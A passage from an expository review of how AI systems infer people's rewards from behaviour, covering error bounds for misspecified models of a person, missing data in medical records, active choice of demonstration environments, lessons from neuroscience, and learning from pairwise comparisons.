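No model of a person will be exactly right, so Hong and colleagues studied how far an error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They first show that, for any task with continuous actions and any recording of behavior, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only at the precise actions in the recording, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely to happen in practice.

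Their second result is a guarantee. Let $w^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\hat w$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\hat\pi$ the assumed one. Then, on average over recordings,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w - w^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The constant $c$ measures how sharply the probability of the recorded actions falls as the reward parameters move away from their best values. If $c$ stays fixed, halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the error in the reward.

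Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a woman sets the heating in a holiday home before she arrives. She wants 20°C but wrongly thinks the system delivers 2 degrees less than its setting, so she sets it to 22 on average. A program that assumes she understands the system will infer that she wants 22. If her settings have a standard deviation of 1, then $c$ is 1 and the divergence between her policy and the assumed one is 2. The limit on the squared error is 4, which equals the program's actual squared error. If her settings have a standard deviation of 4, the divergence is only 0.125, but $c$ falls to 1/16 and the program is still off by 2 degrees. A model can therefore closely match a person's erratic behavior and still be badly wrong about what they want.

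The guarantee needs two assumptions. The first is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person choose it less, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where this fails. The second is that only one reward fits the recording, which ignores the trade-offs between beliefs and costs. In their experiments with simulated and human players in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the player did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how a person's policy can differ from each of the standard models without making the inferred reward wrong.

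Knowing an agent's reward is still not enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of both exactly. In the training data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well on the first treatment and half do well on the second, so the first has an average advantage of 0.2 over all patients.

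Suppose doctors now give everyone a drug that makes their blood pressure good. The training data don't show how the other 60% of patients respond to treatment in this condition, so the system's internal model could predict any advantage for either treatment. The advantage it expects from the first treatment could be anywhere from $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ to $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, and an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Watching the system in more environments narrows the range. An observer who knows only that something about blood pressure has changed can't rule out either choice. An AI system that knows a person's goals perfectly faces the same uncertainty when predicting what she will do next.

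### When the recording leaves something out

In inverse rational control, the experimenter usually knows more about the state of the world than the subject does, but with medical records, the doctor often knows more than the analyst. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard method will infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

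Benac and colleagues first fit a single reward to all patients using the information in their records. They then hold that reward fixed and look for the smallest extra rewards for each patient that would make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The average size of these extra rewards indicates how much information might be missing from the records. The table shows the results for a cancer simulator and for real records of treating low blood pressure in intensive care.

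| Data | What the analyst sees | Actions matched with one reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
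| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The better match is weak evidence on its own, because the intensive-care model's 120 adjustable numbers for each patient's stay are fitted to the same decisions used to measure the match. The last column is more informative because it shows that the adjustments grow when the analyst hides useful information and barely change when variables that predict little are added.

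The adjustments measure missing information only if the doctors were right, as Benac and colleagues explicitly assume. Fitting the choices of a doctor who wrongly thinks a drug is dangerous for some patients would also require adjustments. The method can show where the single reward fails, but an analyst still has to find out whether the doctor knew more than the records or was mistaken.

### Choosing what to watch

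Watching someone in several environments can reveal rewards that one environment leaves ambiguous. Because demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning system choose the environment for each new demonstration. The system first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose demonstrations should be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, with this method, the loss in performance from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments.

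On sets of 100 small mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. In another test, the full two-phase method learned from ten varied environments and then acted in 1,000 new ones. Its worst shortfall was 30% smaller than when taking environments in turn and 44% smaller than when learning from a single environment.

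The system often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. The simulated expert knows that it can't reach them and wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than another. A person who didn't know about the walls would keep heading for a goal, and the system might infer that she liked the squares next to the wall. Villin and colleagues show that departures from optimal behavior add error in proportion to their size. Unfamiliar environments may increase that error with people, because people can be wrong about more things in them.

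### What could carry over from neuroscience

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that many recent methods learn directly from recorded events without a model of the world, and so tacitly assume that people's expectations match what actually happens. It finds little work on whether people choose poorly because they can't work out the best action or because they have false beliefs. Three practices from inverse rational control would help.

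Inverse rational control models what the agent could and couldn't see. In the light-dark example, a method that left this out inferred that the agent liked the lamp, when it was actually looking for information. A household robot using such a method could make the same mistake when it watches someone turn on lights to look for her keys.

Inverse rational control can also return a joint posterior over beliefs and costs instead of a single reward. For example, someone may move a wheelchair joystick timidly because she thinks the motor is weaker than it is, or because she finds the joystick tiring. She needs an explanation in the first case and an easier joystick in the second. A robot whose posterior includes both possibilities has a reason to find out more before acting.

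Finally, neuroscientists have checked some of their estimates against independent measurements. Forced-choice thresholds showed that the perceptual noise fitted to tracking data was more than twice as large as it should have been, an error that no fit to the tracking data could have revealed. Reddy and colleagues did not check their players' beliefs this way, but they could have paused the game and asked players to mark where the spacecraft would be a second later.

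Other strengths of this work depend on laboratory conditions. Straub and colleagues fitted eleven parameters to about 40 minutes of tracking per person, while the Google Maps reward has more than three parameters for every trip. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for beliefs in their continuous tasks and say that using more would require better ways of restricting them. Experimenters also know the structure of a task because they designed it, but nobody can list everything a person might be wrong about when she chooses a school or a medical treatment. She also won't make that choice hundreds of times under the same conditions.

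The fitted costs also differ in kind from the preferences an AI system might need to learn. An effort cost describes how much of the gap to a target someone leaves uncorrected over a few seconds of hand movement. It can help a robot decide how hard to push when helping someone lift a box, but the robot can't tell from it whether that person would rather carry the box alone. Someone who puts little effort into moving a cursor may still choose strenuous activities such as mountain climbing.

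### Asking people instead

Another way to avoid mistaking people's errors for their preferences is to ask them which outcomes they prefer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A Lunar Lander player who misjudges the speed of the game can still recognize the clip in which the spacecraft lands between the flags. Her false belief about the controls doesn't affect her choice because she isn't flying. When people can recognize a goal on sight, this seems a better starting point for learning it than inferring both goals and beliefs from clumsy demonstrations.

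But her beliefs matter again if the clip stops while the spacecraft is still in the air, because she then has to predict what will happen. She may also miss something, since a robot that sweeps dirt under a rug can look as good on video as one that removes it. Comparisons are a kind of behavior too, and the speed experiments showed that people's choices between two patterns depend on contrast as well as on real speed. So a system that learns from comparisons still needs a model of how people make them, though the model can be simpler.

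Hong and colleagues argue for continuing to model errors. Under their assumptions, a better model of the person gives a tighter guarantee on the inferred reward. They also cite a 2021 finding by Chan and colleagues that a person with a known bias can reveal more about her reward than an optimal one. Some kinds of help also leave no time for questions, as in Lunar Lander, where the computer had to respond to every button press.

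A system could also combine the two approaches by learning the reward from instructions or comparisons and then inferring beliefs from behavior, the order Reddy and colleagues used. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, fitting both at once, as long as people act on the same goals they express when asked. Someone who says she wants to walk more but takes the car may be wrong about the distance, or she may mind the effort more than she admits.
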